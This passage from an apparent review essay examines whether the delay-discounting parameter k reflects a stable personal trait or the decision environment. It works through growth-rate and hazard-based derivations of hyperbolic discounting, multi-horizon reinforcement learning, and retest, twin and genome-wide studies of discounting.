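On the combined curve, value falls at a proportional rate of r + 1/(H + D). With Adamou and colleagues' illustrative values, an r of 0.4 per year and an H of 0.65 years, the rate is about 1.9 per year at the start and 0.5 after ten years. Discounting looks hyperbolic at short delays and exponential at long ones. The rate never falls below r, the return on wealth, whereas on the simple hyperbola it keeps falling towards zero.

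The theory is an unusually pure version of the view that discounting depends on the decision environment. Under it, the same person with the same aim might discount exponentially in one job, hyperbolically in another, and not at all in a third. Adamou and colleagues describe it as a shift from psychological to circumstantial explanations of discounting.

### The trouble with one over the horizon

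In the hyperbolic case, the theory also says exactly when a preference reversal should happen. Setting the two payment rates equal and solving for H gives the critical horizon

H* = D × A₁/(A₂ − A₁).

For $100 and $150 a year apart, H* is two years. When the $100 is two years away and the $150 is three, both earn $50 a year. When the $100 is four years away, it earns $25 a year and the $150 earns $30, so Fiona plans to wait for the $150. When the $100 is one year away, it earns $100 a year and the $150 earns $75, so she takes the $100.

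Adamou and colleagues call such a switch "a change of circumstances and not of mind", since Fiona prefers faster growth throughout. But the switch is good for growth only if the next opportunity will be as close as this one has become. Measured from when she first made her plan, switching earns her $25 a year instead of $30. It also frees her a year early, but that year has to bring in at least $50 to make up for the smaller payment. It will if payments of $100 now come along every year. If opportunities keep coming as slowly as this one did, the extra year is worth roughly $30, and Fiona should stick to her plan.

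Adamou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their growth rates are, in effect, those a person would achieve by repeating the choice, and they concede that the model becomes less realistic as the horizon approaches zero, because the repetitions would have to be impossibly frequent. At a horizon of zero, 1/H is infinite, so a person in the model would choose any immediate payment over any delayed one, even $1 now over $10,000 tomorrow.

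This is a serious limitation, because the standard discounting task offers an immediate payment, as did all of Myerson and Green's cards. H was therefore always zero, so a k of 1/H would have been infinite for every student. The observed values of k were finite and differed enormously between students.

Adamou and colleagues nonetheless credit the result k = 1/H to Myerson and Green. The algebra is nearly the same, but the intervals are different. Myerson and Green's m begins when the reward arrives and ends at the next choice, while H begins at the choice and ends when the earlier reward arrives. Someone who is offered cash on the spot, but gets such offers only every few years, has a long m and an H of zero. Myerson and Green's formula gives this person a low k.

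### Separating the gap, the horizon and the person

The two intervals can also occur together. Suppose a person waits H for the earlier payment, or H + D for the later one, and then waits m for the next choice. The payments earn A₁/(m + H) and A₂/(m + H + D) per unit of time. The person is indifferent when

A₁/A₂ = 1/(1 + D/(m + H)).

An experimenter who looked only at how the delay between the payments reduced the later one's relative value would find an effective parameter of 1/(m + H). This parameter is finite at a horizon of zero, which removes the worst problem with 1/H, and it still falls as the horizon grows.

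Unfortunately for anyone hoping to refute the trait reading this way, a fixed personal k produces the same pattern. Someone with Mazur's hyperbola in their head values the two payments at A₁/(1 + kH) and A₂/(1 + k(H + D)). At indifference,

A₁/A₂ = (1 + kH)/(1 + kH + kD) = 1/(1 + D/(1/k + H)).

The effective parameter is now 1/(1/k + H), which equals the earlier one when 1/k = m. An experiment that changes only the horizon therefore can't distinguish a person with a lasting k of 1 per year from one who gets a new choice one year after each payment. Both switch from $150 to $100 when the earlier payment is less than a year away.

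Changing the choice gap does separate them. The table gives the effective parameter, per year, for three imaginary choosers.

| What the parameter comes from | H = 0 | H = 1 year | H = 4 years | H = 0, with the gap doubled to 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal k of 1 per year | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A choice gap of 1 year | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The horizon alone | infinite | 1 | 0.25 | infinite |

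Varying the horizon is still useful for testing the last row. All three accounts predict that the reciprocal of the effective parameter, plotted against H, is a straight line with a slope of one. The line passes through the origin if only the horizon matters, and otherwise crosses the vertical axis at 1/k or m. If people are instead applying an interest rate, the line should be flat, and the parameter should change only when the return on money does.

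Changing the gap gives a clear answer only if k changes in response. A fixed trait can't explain k changing by the predicted amount. But if k stays the same, the chooser may have a lasting trait, or may still be using an m learned over twenty years of ordinary life that an afternoon in a laboratory hasn't changed. Running more rounds makes the second explanation less likely, but this is far easier with a pigeon, which will complete thousands of them, than with a student considering $1,000.

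### Wealth as part of the environment

Adaptive time frames combined with multiplicative growth also imply that people should become more patient as they become richer. Adamou and colleagues give the example of a choice between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two, with savings that earn 3% a year.

For a person with $500, the savings grow to $515 in a year, and adding $1,000 makes $1,515. Wealth has roughly tripled in one year, a growth rate of 1.1 per year on the logarithmic scale. If the person waits, the savings grow to $531 in two years, and adding $2,500 makes $3,031. Wealth has then grown sixfold in two years, or about two and a half times each year, which is a rate of only 0.9, so the earlier payment gives faster growth.

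For a person with $5,500, the earlier payment leads to $6,667 after one year, a growth rate of 0.19 per year. The later one leads to $8,340 after two years, a rate of 0.21 per year, so this person should wait. Below a starting wealth of about $2,277, the choice switches to the earlier payment.

Someone who knew only the two choices would probably conclude that the first person was more impatient. In the theory, both people have the same aim and face the same offer, and they differ only in their bank balances. Adamou and colleagues cite studies in which people with more income or wealth discounted less steeply. This correlation would also be expected if discounting were a trait, since patient people save more. Telling the two explanations apart requires a change in wealth that people did not cause themselves.

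The reasoning behind the example has a gap, however, because choosing the faster growth rate can leave a person poorer on the same date. Suppose the person with $500 takes the $1,000, and a year later receives the same offer and takes $1,000 again. They end the second year with about $2,561, or $470 less than if they had waited for the $2,500. The second payment would have to be about $1,470 to match waiting.

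So the result depends on how opportunities grow. Comparing logarithmic growth rates is right if each new payment is proportional to the wealth a person has already built up, as the returns on a business might be, but not if each payment is a fixed $1,000, even when the person keeps the money in an account that earns compound interest. A poor person might still sensibly take the earlier payment because they need it for food or rent, but the growth model does not include that reason.

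The time frame affects the choice even for very wealthy people. As wealth rises, the critical size of the later payment in this example approaches $2,061, about twice the earlier payment plus a year's interest. A millionaire maximising growth in an adaptive time frame would therefore turn down $2,000 in two years for $1,000 in one. That choice is reasonable for a freelancer whose second year would be taken up by the larger project, but someone who only has to wait for a bank transfer would lose nearly $1,000 by making it.

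### Slow growth and steep discounting look alike

The growth theory explains k partly by the return on money. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) develop this idea into a general rule for decisions about waiting in economics, biology and machine learning. They calculate the value of a delayed reward by multiplying the reward, which may grow during the wait, by a discount function, which shrinks. The chooser should wait as long as the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two are equal.

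In one of their examples, a reward grows by the same amount every year and the chooser discounts at a constant 5% a year. The reward is proportional to the time since it started growing, so its percentage growth in any year is one divided by its age. That growth rate falls to 5% in year 20, which is the best time to collect. In year 15, waiting another five years makes the reward 33% larger. An increase of 28% is enough to offset five years of discounting, so the chooser waits. In year 20, another five years would add only 25%, so the chooser takes the reward. An observer who had not noticed the reward's growth slowing down would think that the chooser had become less patient, even though the discount rate had not changed.

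Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that, in general, slower reward growth and faster discounting have the same effect on choices, because only the difference between the two rates matters. For example, two people might each own a case of wine. The first expects its price to rise by 6% a year and discounts the future at 8%, while the second expects a rise of 2% and discounts at 4%. Both sell today. A researcher who assumes that everyone expects 6% will conclude that both discount at 8%, which is twice the second person's actual rate.

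The second owner need not be pessimistic about the average price, because in Tannira and Bettencourt's model volatility also lowers the effective growth rate. The reduction is half the square of the volatility, multiplied by the person's risk aversion. With a volatility of 20% a year and a risk aversion of 2, it is four percentage points, so an average rise of 6% a year counts as 2%.

This difficulty also affects discounting questionnaires. The researcher knows exactly how much larger the later reward is, but not what else the chooser could do with the earlier one, such as paying off an expensive debt. Tannira and Bettencourt also suggest that someone with a single underlying discount rate should still seem to discount food more steeply than money, because food spoils and money can earn interest. People who have barely enough to live on will also appear very impatient in standard measurements,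 since they can hardly cut their spending today whatever return they are offered.

Tannira and Bettencourt take this to favour explaining patience by rewards and hazards rather than by subjective traits. Their equivalence supports that conclusion less than they suggest, because slow reward growth and steep discounting can produce the same choices, and we can't tell from choices alone which is present. Their retirement model has the same problem. It gives everyone the same discount rate, based on mortality, and gives more educated people wages that peak later and higher. The best age to retire then falls between 62 and 67, and is later for the more educated. This shows that wages could make people who discount identically appear to differ in patience. But Tannira and Bettencourt assumed the identical discounting, as they acknowledge, and people with the same wages but different discount rates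 could also retire at different ages.

They therefore ask experimenters to measure or manipulate the growth of rewards separately from the hazards of waiting, instead of estimating a single discount rate from choices. With the twelve students who were given the cards, the experimenters would have had to find out what return each student could get on $1,000 and how often they received such a sum, as well as how long they would wait for it.

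## Deriving the parameter from the risk of waiting

A chooser who waits for a reward may never get it. The debtor may default, another animal may find the hidden food, or the chooser may die first. Myerson and Green's second derivation of the hyperbola starts from this risk and leaves out the time between opportunities. The chooser multiplies the amount by the chance of still getting it after the delay, so k measures either how risky waiting is, which is a feature of the environment, or how risky the chooser believes it is, which is a feature of the person.

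### Constant and falling hazards

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which don't care about ripeness, may arrive first and eat everything. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per hour, however long the bird has already waited. Out of many such bushes, the crows strip the same proportion of the remaining ones every hour, so a fraction e^(−0.1D) still has fruit after D hours. That is 67% after four hours and 37% after ten. A bird that wants the most fruit on average should multiply the crop by this fraction. With any constant hazard λ, the value of a delayed reward is

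V = Ae^(−λD),

which is the exponential, with the hazard as its k.

For a hyperbola, the hazard must fall during the wait. Myerson and Green's expected value model uses a hazard of k/(1 + kD). If k is 1 per year, the hazard is 1 per year at the start, 0.5 after one year and 0.2 after four. Adding up the hazard from the start of the wait to delay D gives ln(1 + kD). The chance that the reward survives is e raised to minus this total, or 1/(1 + kD). Multiplying this chance by the amount A gives Mazur's formula.

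The algebra is right but explains little by itself, because the assumed hazard is the hyperbola's own discount rate relabeled as a risk. Any smoothly falling discount curve could be derived from a hazard in the same way. The model gives no reason for the hazard to fall, and Dasgupta and Maskin see none in most settings.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) explains how the risk of waiting on a promise can fall over time. Suppose some promises are empty from the start and the rest are sound. A promise of money in a week might be empty, but one that has held for a year is almost certainly sound, so an extra week then adds hardly any risk. The risk falls because the empty promises have dropped out by then, not because any single promise has become safer.

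### A constant hazard that the chooser does not know

In 1998 Sozou showed that this kind of sorting can produce an exact hyperbola. The hazard in his model is constant, but the chooser doesn't know it. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, gives the example of a creditor, who should demand interest that matches the debtor's chance of default per unit of time. A creditor who is unsure of that chance should average over the possible hazards, weighting each by its probability.

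Sozou takes the weights from an exponential prior,

p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k),

where a prior is a person's belief before any evidence comes in. The mean of this one is k. Low hazards are the most likely, but there is a 37% chance that the hazard is above k and a 5% chance that it is more than three times k. For any particular λ, the reward survives a delay D with probability e^(−λD). The average over all possible hazards is

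∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + D)) dλ.

The integral of e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is 1/c. Here c is 1/k + D, so the chance of survival is

(1/k) × 1/(1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD).

Sozou's explanation works with a constant hazard, as long as the person doesn't know its rate, whereas Myerson and Green needed the hazard itself to fall. One person averaging over possible hazards produces the same hyperbolic-looking curve as averaging the two exponential students did. Someone who thinks hazards of 0.1 and 0.01 per month are equally likely will value $1,000 in a year at $594, which was also the students' average. If the reward is still there several years later, the hazard was probably the lower one.

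In Sozou's model, k is the hazard the person expects. Takahashi and colleagues point out that k measures a person's estimate of risk rather than their aversion to it, so two people with different values of k disagree about how risky it is to wait.

### The exponent as a degree of certainty

The exponential prior is one choice among many. A more flexible family, the gamma distributions, has a second parameter for how spread out the belief is. Tannira and Bettencourt and Halevy both use it, and averaging over a gamma prior gives

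V = A/(1 + kD)^s,

the formula that Myerson and Green fitted to their students. The expected hazard is now k times s, and the exponent s, called the shape, fixes the spread. As a share of the mean, the standard deviation of the belief is 1/√s. Sozou's prior is the case where s is 1. As s grows with the mean held fixed, the person approaches certainty about the hazard, which is why the curve then turns into an exponential.

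The table shows four people who all expect a hazard of 0.4 per year.

| Exponent s | k, per year | Spread of belief, as a share of the mean | Chance the reward survives 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 141% | 75% | 45% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 100% | 71% | 33% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 45% | 68% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Certain of the hazard | – | 0% | 67% | 14% | 0.005% |

They differ little over one year but enormously over 25. The least certain person is the most patient at long delays because only that person gives much weight to the possibility that the hazard is close to zero.

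Subject 9's strange parameters make sense on this account. A k of 0.0002 per month with an s of 46.6 describes someone who expects a hazard of about 0.9% a month and is sure of it to within 15% or so. Once s is free to vary, the expected hazard is k times s rather than k alone. The heroin users in Cheng and González-Vallejo's comparison had a median k fourteen times that of the other group, but multiplying the medians of k and s gives an expected hazard only about seven times as high.

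Myerson and Green had explained s by how people perceive sums and delays. Uncertainty about risk produces the same curve, so a good fit can't show which explanation is correct.

### The size of the risk

If k is an expected hazard, the students' values reflect how much risk they saw of losing the money while they waited. The table uses the simple hyperbola and the k values from 1995.

| Student | k, per month | Lost within a month | Within a year | Within ten years |
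|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient, $1,000 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 7% | 42% |
| Median, $10,000 | 0.010 | 1% | 11% | 55% |
| Median, $1,000 | 0.033 | 3% | 28% | 80% |
| Least patient, $1,000 | 17.4 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

A 28% chance of losing a payment within a year is high but not absurd for a loan to an unreliable friend. It is hard to believe that anyone, after thinking it over, would give a promised payment a 95% chance of being lost within a month, even allowing for the extrapolation behind that student's k.

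If risk explains the two medians, the typical student would also have to think a promise of $10,000 much safer than a promise of $1,000, though an unreliable payer has, if anything, more reason to break the larger one. The hazard derivations multiply the amount by a probability that does not depend on it, so they produce no magnitude effect without an added assumption that people trust larger promises more.

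Part of the apparent risk may come from assuming that each dollar brings equal satisfaction. If the median student's satisfaction rises with the square root of the sum, valuing $1,000 in a year at $716 now implies a 15% chance of loss, which is still high, instead of 28%.

The risk of death is too low to explain the students' k. Their median k is 0.033 per month, or 0.4 per year. The mortality formula in Tannira and Bettencourt's retirement model gives a hazard of about 0.0006 per year at age 20, which is more than six hundred times smaller than the median and over a hundred times smaller than even the most patient student's k. At 65, the life tables they cite give a hazard between 0.01 and 0.016 per year, still at least 25 times smaller than the students' median. Across studies of people and animals, they estimate that mortality risk is one to two orders of magnitude too small to account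 for measured discount rates.

Mortality also rises with age after childhood, whereas a hyperbolic discount rate requires the expected hazard to fall. Halevy addresses this by supposing that people don't know how frail they are. Each year they survive is evidence that they are less frail, which may lower their expected hazard by more than ageing raises it. With an exponential prior over frailty, this happens only if the expected hazard at the start exceeds the proportional rate at which ageing raises it. In Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, the ageing component grows by 9% a year. A 20-year-old would therefore have to expect a hazard above 0.09 per year, but the formula gives 0.0006, so the explanation fails for actual deaths by a factor of more than a hundred. Halevy does not rely on actual deaths, though, and treats an uncertain lifetime as a metaphor that also covers broken promises.

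Tannira and Bettencourt explain the shortfall by saying that mortality is only one of several contributions. Separate constant hazards do add. If death, default and spoilage have hazards of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1 per year, the total is 0.151. But several items on their list are not hazards. Missed opportunities, volatile returns and the pressure of having barely enough to live on can each make a person take the money now, even when certain that the later payment would come. Adding these items may bring the total up to the observed k, but Sozou's interpretation of k would then no longer apply. And a sum that may include anything can match any k unless someone measures the terms separately, as biologists can when they count how often something interrupts a feeding bird.

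### Promises that have already held

The hazard models predict that people will be more patient about distant choices than near ones, but they don't predict that people will change their minds.

In the earlier choice between $100 and $150 a year later, a person with a fixed k of 1 per year planned to wait when the payments were four years off and worth $20 and $25, but took the $100 once it was available. If k is instead Sozou's expected hazard, four years without a loss have lowered it to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2 per year. The $150 is then worth 150/1.2 = $125, so the person still waits.

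In the notation for choices with a horizon, the effective parameter is 1/(1/k + H). As the payments get four years closer, H falls by four years and 1/k rises by four years, so the effective parameter doesn't change. Dasgupta and Maskin raise this as an objection to Sozou, but they overstate it when they write that the person should become even more resolved than before. The larger payment is worth 1.25 times the smaller at both dates.

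Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves the general result for a person who maximises expected utility, weighting the satisfaction from each outcome by its probability. If a reward available today is certain, and the chance of getting a later one falls steadily towards zero with its date, this person will never reverse a preference merely because time has passed, whether the hazard is constant, falling or unknown. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, similarly argues that inconsistency depends on using relative instead of objective time, not on the shape of the curve. Sozou's model measures time from when the reward is promised, and a new decision does not restart the count.

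Dasgupta and Maskin accordingly separate two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". One compares a near choice with a different, distant one, and the other compares the same choice at two dates. Sozou explains only the first. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because in 2005 Halevy knew of no experiment on falling impatience that had questioned people at more than one date. The difference also suggests a test that few of the other derivations provide. An experimenter could ask people to value a year-old promise that has held so far and a new promise of the same sum on the same day. People should value the two equally if k is a fixed personal trait, but should value the old promise more if k reflects the hazard they expect.

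Hazards can still cause real reversals in someone who departs from expected utility. Many people prefer a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $130, but prefer a 20% chance of $130 to a 25% chance of $100, although the ratio of probabilities is the same in each pair. Economists call this the common ratio effect. Suppose a fifth of promises fail each year, and the $130 is due one year after the $100. When the $100 is a little over six years away, the chances of receiving the $100 and the $130 are about 25% and 20%, so the person plans to wait for the $130. When the $100 is available immediately, it is certain and the $130 has only an 80% chance, so the person takes the $100. Saito shows that, when time is continuous, people with this attitude to risk are exactly those whose preferences reverse hyperbolically. In this account, the environment sets the hazard, but preferences reverse because of the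 person's attitude to risk.

### Fruit that may ripen early

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation keeps expected utility but adds uncertainty about when the fruit will ripen. The blackbird can watch either the raspberries or the blackberry bush beside them, which has a bigger crop that will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen earlier than usual.

In an invented example, the raspberries are worth 10 and normally ripen after four hours, while the blackberries are worth 13 and normally ripen after ten. The crows' hazard is 0.1 per hour at both bushes. Judged from the start, each bush has an 8% chance of ripening in any given hour before its normal time. At the outset, the expected value is 7.2 for the raspberries and 7.5 for the blackberries, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened three hours later, the expected values are 9.1 for the raspberries and 8.6 for the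 blackberries. The bird should have switched after about an hour and a half.

Without the chance of early ripening, the hazard alone would make the raspberries better throughout, at 6.7 against 4.8. The blackberries were attractive because they might ripen early, and that chance shrinks with every hour they don't. The raspberries lose some of their chance too, but they have less to lose and will soon be ripe anyway. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that such a switch can happen only in this direction, and extend the proof to less regular patterns of early and late arrival. The proof needs some restriction on these patterns, because if only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, waiting through it without their ripening would make them less attractive instead.

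This produces a real and profitable reversal, but not Mazur's curve or any formula for k. It therefore supports the environmental explanation of why choices change, but doesn't predict a number that a researcher could check.

The theory also has to explain experiments in which rewards never come early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals see the size and usual date of a reward but not the odds of early arrival, so evolution gave them urges suited to the average case. They cite experiments, begun by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in 1972, in which pigeons chose between a small meal soon and a larger one later, and could switch before the small one arrived. Many birds that had chosen the larger meal switched. When a third key let them remove the chance to switch, a large fraction of the frequent switchers learned, after many rounds, to peck it and wait. These pigeons learned to work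 around the urge but still had it, which Dasgupta and Maskin admit is something of a puzzle. Such an urge is a response to an ancestral environment, but it behaves like a fixed disposition in the laboratory.

### Certain payments and old habits

Every hazard account faces the same objection. If an experimenter promises the later payment with certainty, the hazard is zero, so k should be zero too. Myerson and Green used hypothetical sums, so there was no risk of default.

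Halevy replies that people may be unable to drop a rule of thumb that has served them well. Where promises are often broken, it makes sense to value anything delayed less, and a line on a questionnaire may not be enough to stop the habit. Halevy takes this idea from the psychologist Julian Rotter, who held that people choose based on expectations they form from experience, and that these expectations become harder to change as experience accumulates. Experiments are needed to find out whether people doubt promised payments.

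The reply is plausible, but it is a large concession, because if the stated risk doesn't affect k, then k measures the risks a person used to face and not those of the present choice. This is the learned-expectation reading, which was weak because it didn't require anyone to specify how fast expectations change. Here the rate follows from the mathematics. A gamma belief with parameters k and s is the one a person would reach, starting with almost no opinion, after seeing s losses in a total waiting time of 1/k. Each further loss adds one to s. Halevy proves that waiting without a loss leaves s unchanged and, if the hazard is constant, adds the time waited to 1/k.

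The median student therefore behaves like someone who has seen one loss in 30 months, and the least patient like someone who has seen one loss in less than two days. After a year in which every promise was kept, the median student's k would fall from 0.033 to 0.024 per month, and the least patient student's from 17.4 to 0.083. The ratio between them would fall from more than 500 to less than 4. A difference based on so little evidence should shrink greatly within a term at university, so if such differences last for years, at least one of the two students is not learning as Sozou's model requires.

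### Whose prior it is

That calculation assumes that all promises share one hazard, which the person doesn't know. The prior then describes that person's uncertainty, which experience would remove. Alternatively, each promise has its own hazard, because some payers are reliable and others aren't. The prior is then the mix of payers in circulation, and it remains even for an experienced person because every new promise is a fresh draw from that mix. The average hazard of the mix is k, which an outsider could find by counting broken promises. On this interpretation, k is a fact about the environment that people may know well or badly.

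Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built the second case into reinforcement learning, in which computer programs learn from rewards. Such programs normally discount exponentially, but theirs learned values at many exponential rates at once and combined them with weights from a hazard prior. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* had earlier obtained a hyperbola from many exponential discounters in a similar way. In a simple test, the program valued paths whose rewards grew more slowly than their lengths, with a new hazard in each round that averaged 0.05 per step. With k set to 0.05, its mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single exponential. Doubling k raised the error to 0.493, and halving k raised it to 0.814, which was worse than the single exponential, so the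 advantage depended on a prior that roughly matched the environment. The method also improved scores on 14 of 19 Atari games, but a version that learned at many rates and acted on only one did about as well, so the gain came from the learning and not from hyperbolic choice.

Later work has replaced the fixed prior with learned weights. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained a program to weight ten discount factors according to its position on a grid. The best time horizon was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items, but 128 steps when a large reward would vanish after a deadline. The best horizon also grew as rewards became sparser. The program adapted its weights when the task changed, although in the deadline task about half the runs settled on discount factors that did poorly when used alone.

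The mix-of-payers interpretation doesn't easily explain the spread in k among the twelve students. If the students at both extremes were well informed, one would have to live among people who break 95% of their promises within a month, and the other among people who break 7% within a year. More plausibly, they knew similar people but drew on different memories when they read the card. One may have thought of a bank and the other of a brother who never repays. The hazards in both memories are facts about the environment, but the derivation doesn't determine which one a person should apply to an imaginary $1,000, and a lasting tendency to think of the brother would look much like a trait.

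## Measuring the same people again, and comparing twins and genomes

When people take a discounting test twice, their ranking by k mostly stays the same, which is the strongest evidence that k is a trait. If k depended on what people happened to imagine while answering, their ranking would change between tests. For example, a student might imagine the money coming from an unreliable brother in March and from a bank in April.

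### Retests after weeks and years

The psychologist Kris Kirby tested people with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a list of 27 choices, such as between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. Someone indifferent between those two sums has a k of (75/55 − 1)/61, or 0.006 per day, so taking the $55 implies a higher k and waiting implies a lower one. The other choices correspond to other values, and each person gets the k that best fits their answers.

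Of the 100 undergraduates who completed the questionnaire, 81 retook it five weeks later and 46 after about a year. Kirby reported in 2009 that the logarithms of k correlated at about .77 over five weeks and .71 over a year. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, describes the one-year figure as comparable to the reliability of personality traits. But more than half of the students had dropped out by then, and those who returned may be steadier than the rest.

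This doubt applies less to a larger study. Strickland, Gelino and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting*, recruited 680 people online and gave them the same questionnaire about every three months for two years. The correlations between pairs of rounds ranged from .78 to .86, with a mean of .83. If steady drift in k were the only reason neighbouring rounds correlated at .85 rather than 1, the correlation between rounds eight quarters apart would be .85⁸, or .27. The lowest correlation was .78, so most of the disagreement between rounds must be noise in the answers, and the underlying k must hardly change in two years.

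The figures are lower across the literature. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability*, pooled 262 measures of delay and probability discounting from 39 samples in 30 publications. The pooled retest correlation was .67 (95% confidence interval .62 to .72). Reliability was highest for delay discounting, adults, money, and retests within a month.

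Some studies fall well below that. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a correlation of .51 between two rounds of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire in 97 people. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, tested 23 Mexican undergraduates three times at two-week intervals and found correlations from .52 to .59. Differences between students accounted for 56% of the variation in scores, and differences between each student's sessions accounted for the rest. With so few students, the confidence interval for the 56% figure ran from 31% to 76%.

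A retest correlation can be low even when people's discount rates are stable. Bruder, Scharer and Peters (2021), in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, explain that a task can't rank people reliably if they hardly differ. Suppose people's lasting values of k have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected retest correlation is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.4²), or .75. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the expected correlation falls to .43. Escobar and colleagues accepted only students with no psychiatric diagnosis and little or no risk of substance problems, which probably made their group more uniform.

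Bruder and colleagues also varied the setting. Their 34 participants made hypothetical choices on three days, in a virtual café, a virtual casino and an ordinary laboratory. Log k had good to excellent reliability, and the differences between settings were mostly small. But none of the participants had a gambling problem, so the casino probably meant little to them.

### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's k

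The invented figures for the test with a retest correlation of .75 also show how much one person's k can vary between tests. If each test has an error of 0.4, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.57 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 3.7. About a third of people would have a k at least 3.7 times higher or lower the second time. A correlation high enough for research on groups can therefore leave a clinician quite unsure whether one patient's k has changed.

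A correlation also doesn't detect any change that everyone shares, like the doubling of k in the invented betting shop. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* reports a milder case, with correlations of .67 and .76 over two years in which the adolescents became more patient on average. In *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats*, 29 rats largely kept their order between two tests, but their average discounting became steeper rather than shallower.

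Adults show little change of this kind. Gelino and colleagues put the average change at about a twentieth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero, and Strickland and colleagues found much the same. The average could also be near zero if large changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so it is only informative together with the correlation.

Because a retest correlation tracks rank rather than level, it might not show the learning predicted by the learned-expectation reading at all. In the learning model built on Sozou's unknown hazard, a year of kept promises would close most of the gap between the least patient student and the median one without changing their order. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether k fell on average and whether its spread narrowed. The steady averages among adults suggest that they are not learning quickly from kept promises,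 though they may have done most of their learning years earlier.

### Twins

Retests show that something lasts, and geneticists use twins to find out where it comes from. Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Let G be the proportion of the variation in k that comes from genes, and F the proportion that comes from the family environment the twins share. If both kinds of twins share the relevant surroundings to the same degree, then

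correlation between identical twins = G + F,

correlation between fraternal twins = G/2 + F.

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives G, which geneticists call heritability. With correlations of .5 and .3, for example, G is 40% and F is 10%. The remaining 50% comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

Anokhin and colleagues (2011), in *Heritability of delay discounting in adolescence*, offered twins a single real choice between $7 now and $10 in a week. The heritability of this choice was 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14, and the same genetic factors seemed to influence it at both ages. The choice shows only whether a person's k is above or below 0.06 per day, so these figures are not heritabilities of k itself. Anokhin, Grant and colleagues (2015), in *The genetics of impulsivity*, used a fuller task, with $100 at various delays,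 and fitted a hyperbola to each twin's choices. Among 560 twins, the heritability of k was 35% at age 16 and 55% at age 18. The heritability of the area under the indifference points was 46% and 62% at the same ages.

These figures are more impressive than they look, because twins can't be expected to resemble each other more closely than they resemble themselves on a second test. If the retest correlation is .7, a heritability of 35% means that genetic differences account for half of the variation the test measures reliably.

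*The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo, 2023) is the best challenge to them. It pooled four earlier twin studies and put the heritability of discounting at 38%, but with a confidence interval from 16% to 59%. The researchers then ran their own experiment with 560 pairs of adult Australian twins, whose average age was 45, and paid them according to one randomly chosen task. Their preferred model estimates discounting together with attitudes to risk, so that people who gain little satisfaction from extra dollars aren't mistaken for impatient people. In this model, genes explained none of the variation in discounting, and the shared family environment explained 33%.

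When Kettlewell and colleagues did not adjust for risk attitudes, the variation they had attributed to family environment was attributed to genes instead. They suggest that earlier twin studies may have measured the heritability of risk aversion. If so, part of what looks like inherited impatience is unrelated to delay. The family result would fit the learned-expectation reading very well, since it implies that a childhood home still affects choices in middle age.

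But the experiment is weak evidence on this point. Only 159 of the pairs were fraternal, and separating the effects of genes and family depends on comparing them with the identical twins. With correlations of around .3 and this many pairs, the simple formula for G has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. A modest change in the model could easily shift variation attributed to genes to family, or the reverse. Kettlewell and colleagues also estimated a constant discount rate with an additional penalty on any delayed reward, so their result is not strictly about the k of a hyperbola.

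### Genomes

Researchers can also look for the genes themselves. In a genome-wide association study, they record which variants people carry at many SNPs, which are points in the DNA where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each SNP, they test whether people with more copies of one variant tend to have a higher k. With millions of tests, some variants will appear to be associated with k by chance, so researchers normally accept only those with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

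An early study of this kind tested 23,217 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. According to *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, the strongest association was with a variant in the gene GPM6B, which has links to serotonin regulation. Its p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, just below the threshold for genome-wide significance.

In *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) increased the sample to 134,935 customers of European ancestry who had completed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. They found 11 regions of the genome associated with log k. GPM6B was not among them, and its p-value was now .053. The new sample included people from the first study, so the association among the added participants must have been close to zero. Thorpe and colleagues think the original result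 may have been a false positive, although mice without the gene differ in behaviour related to impulsivity.

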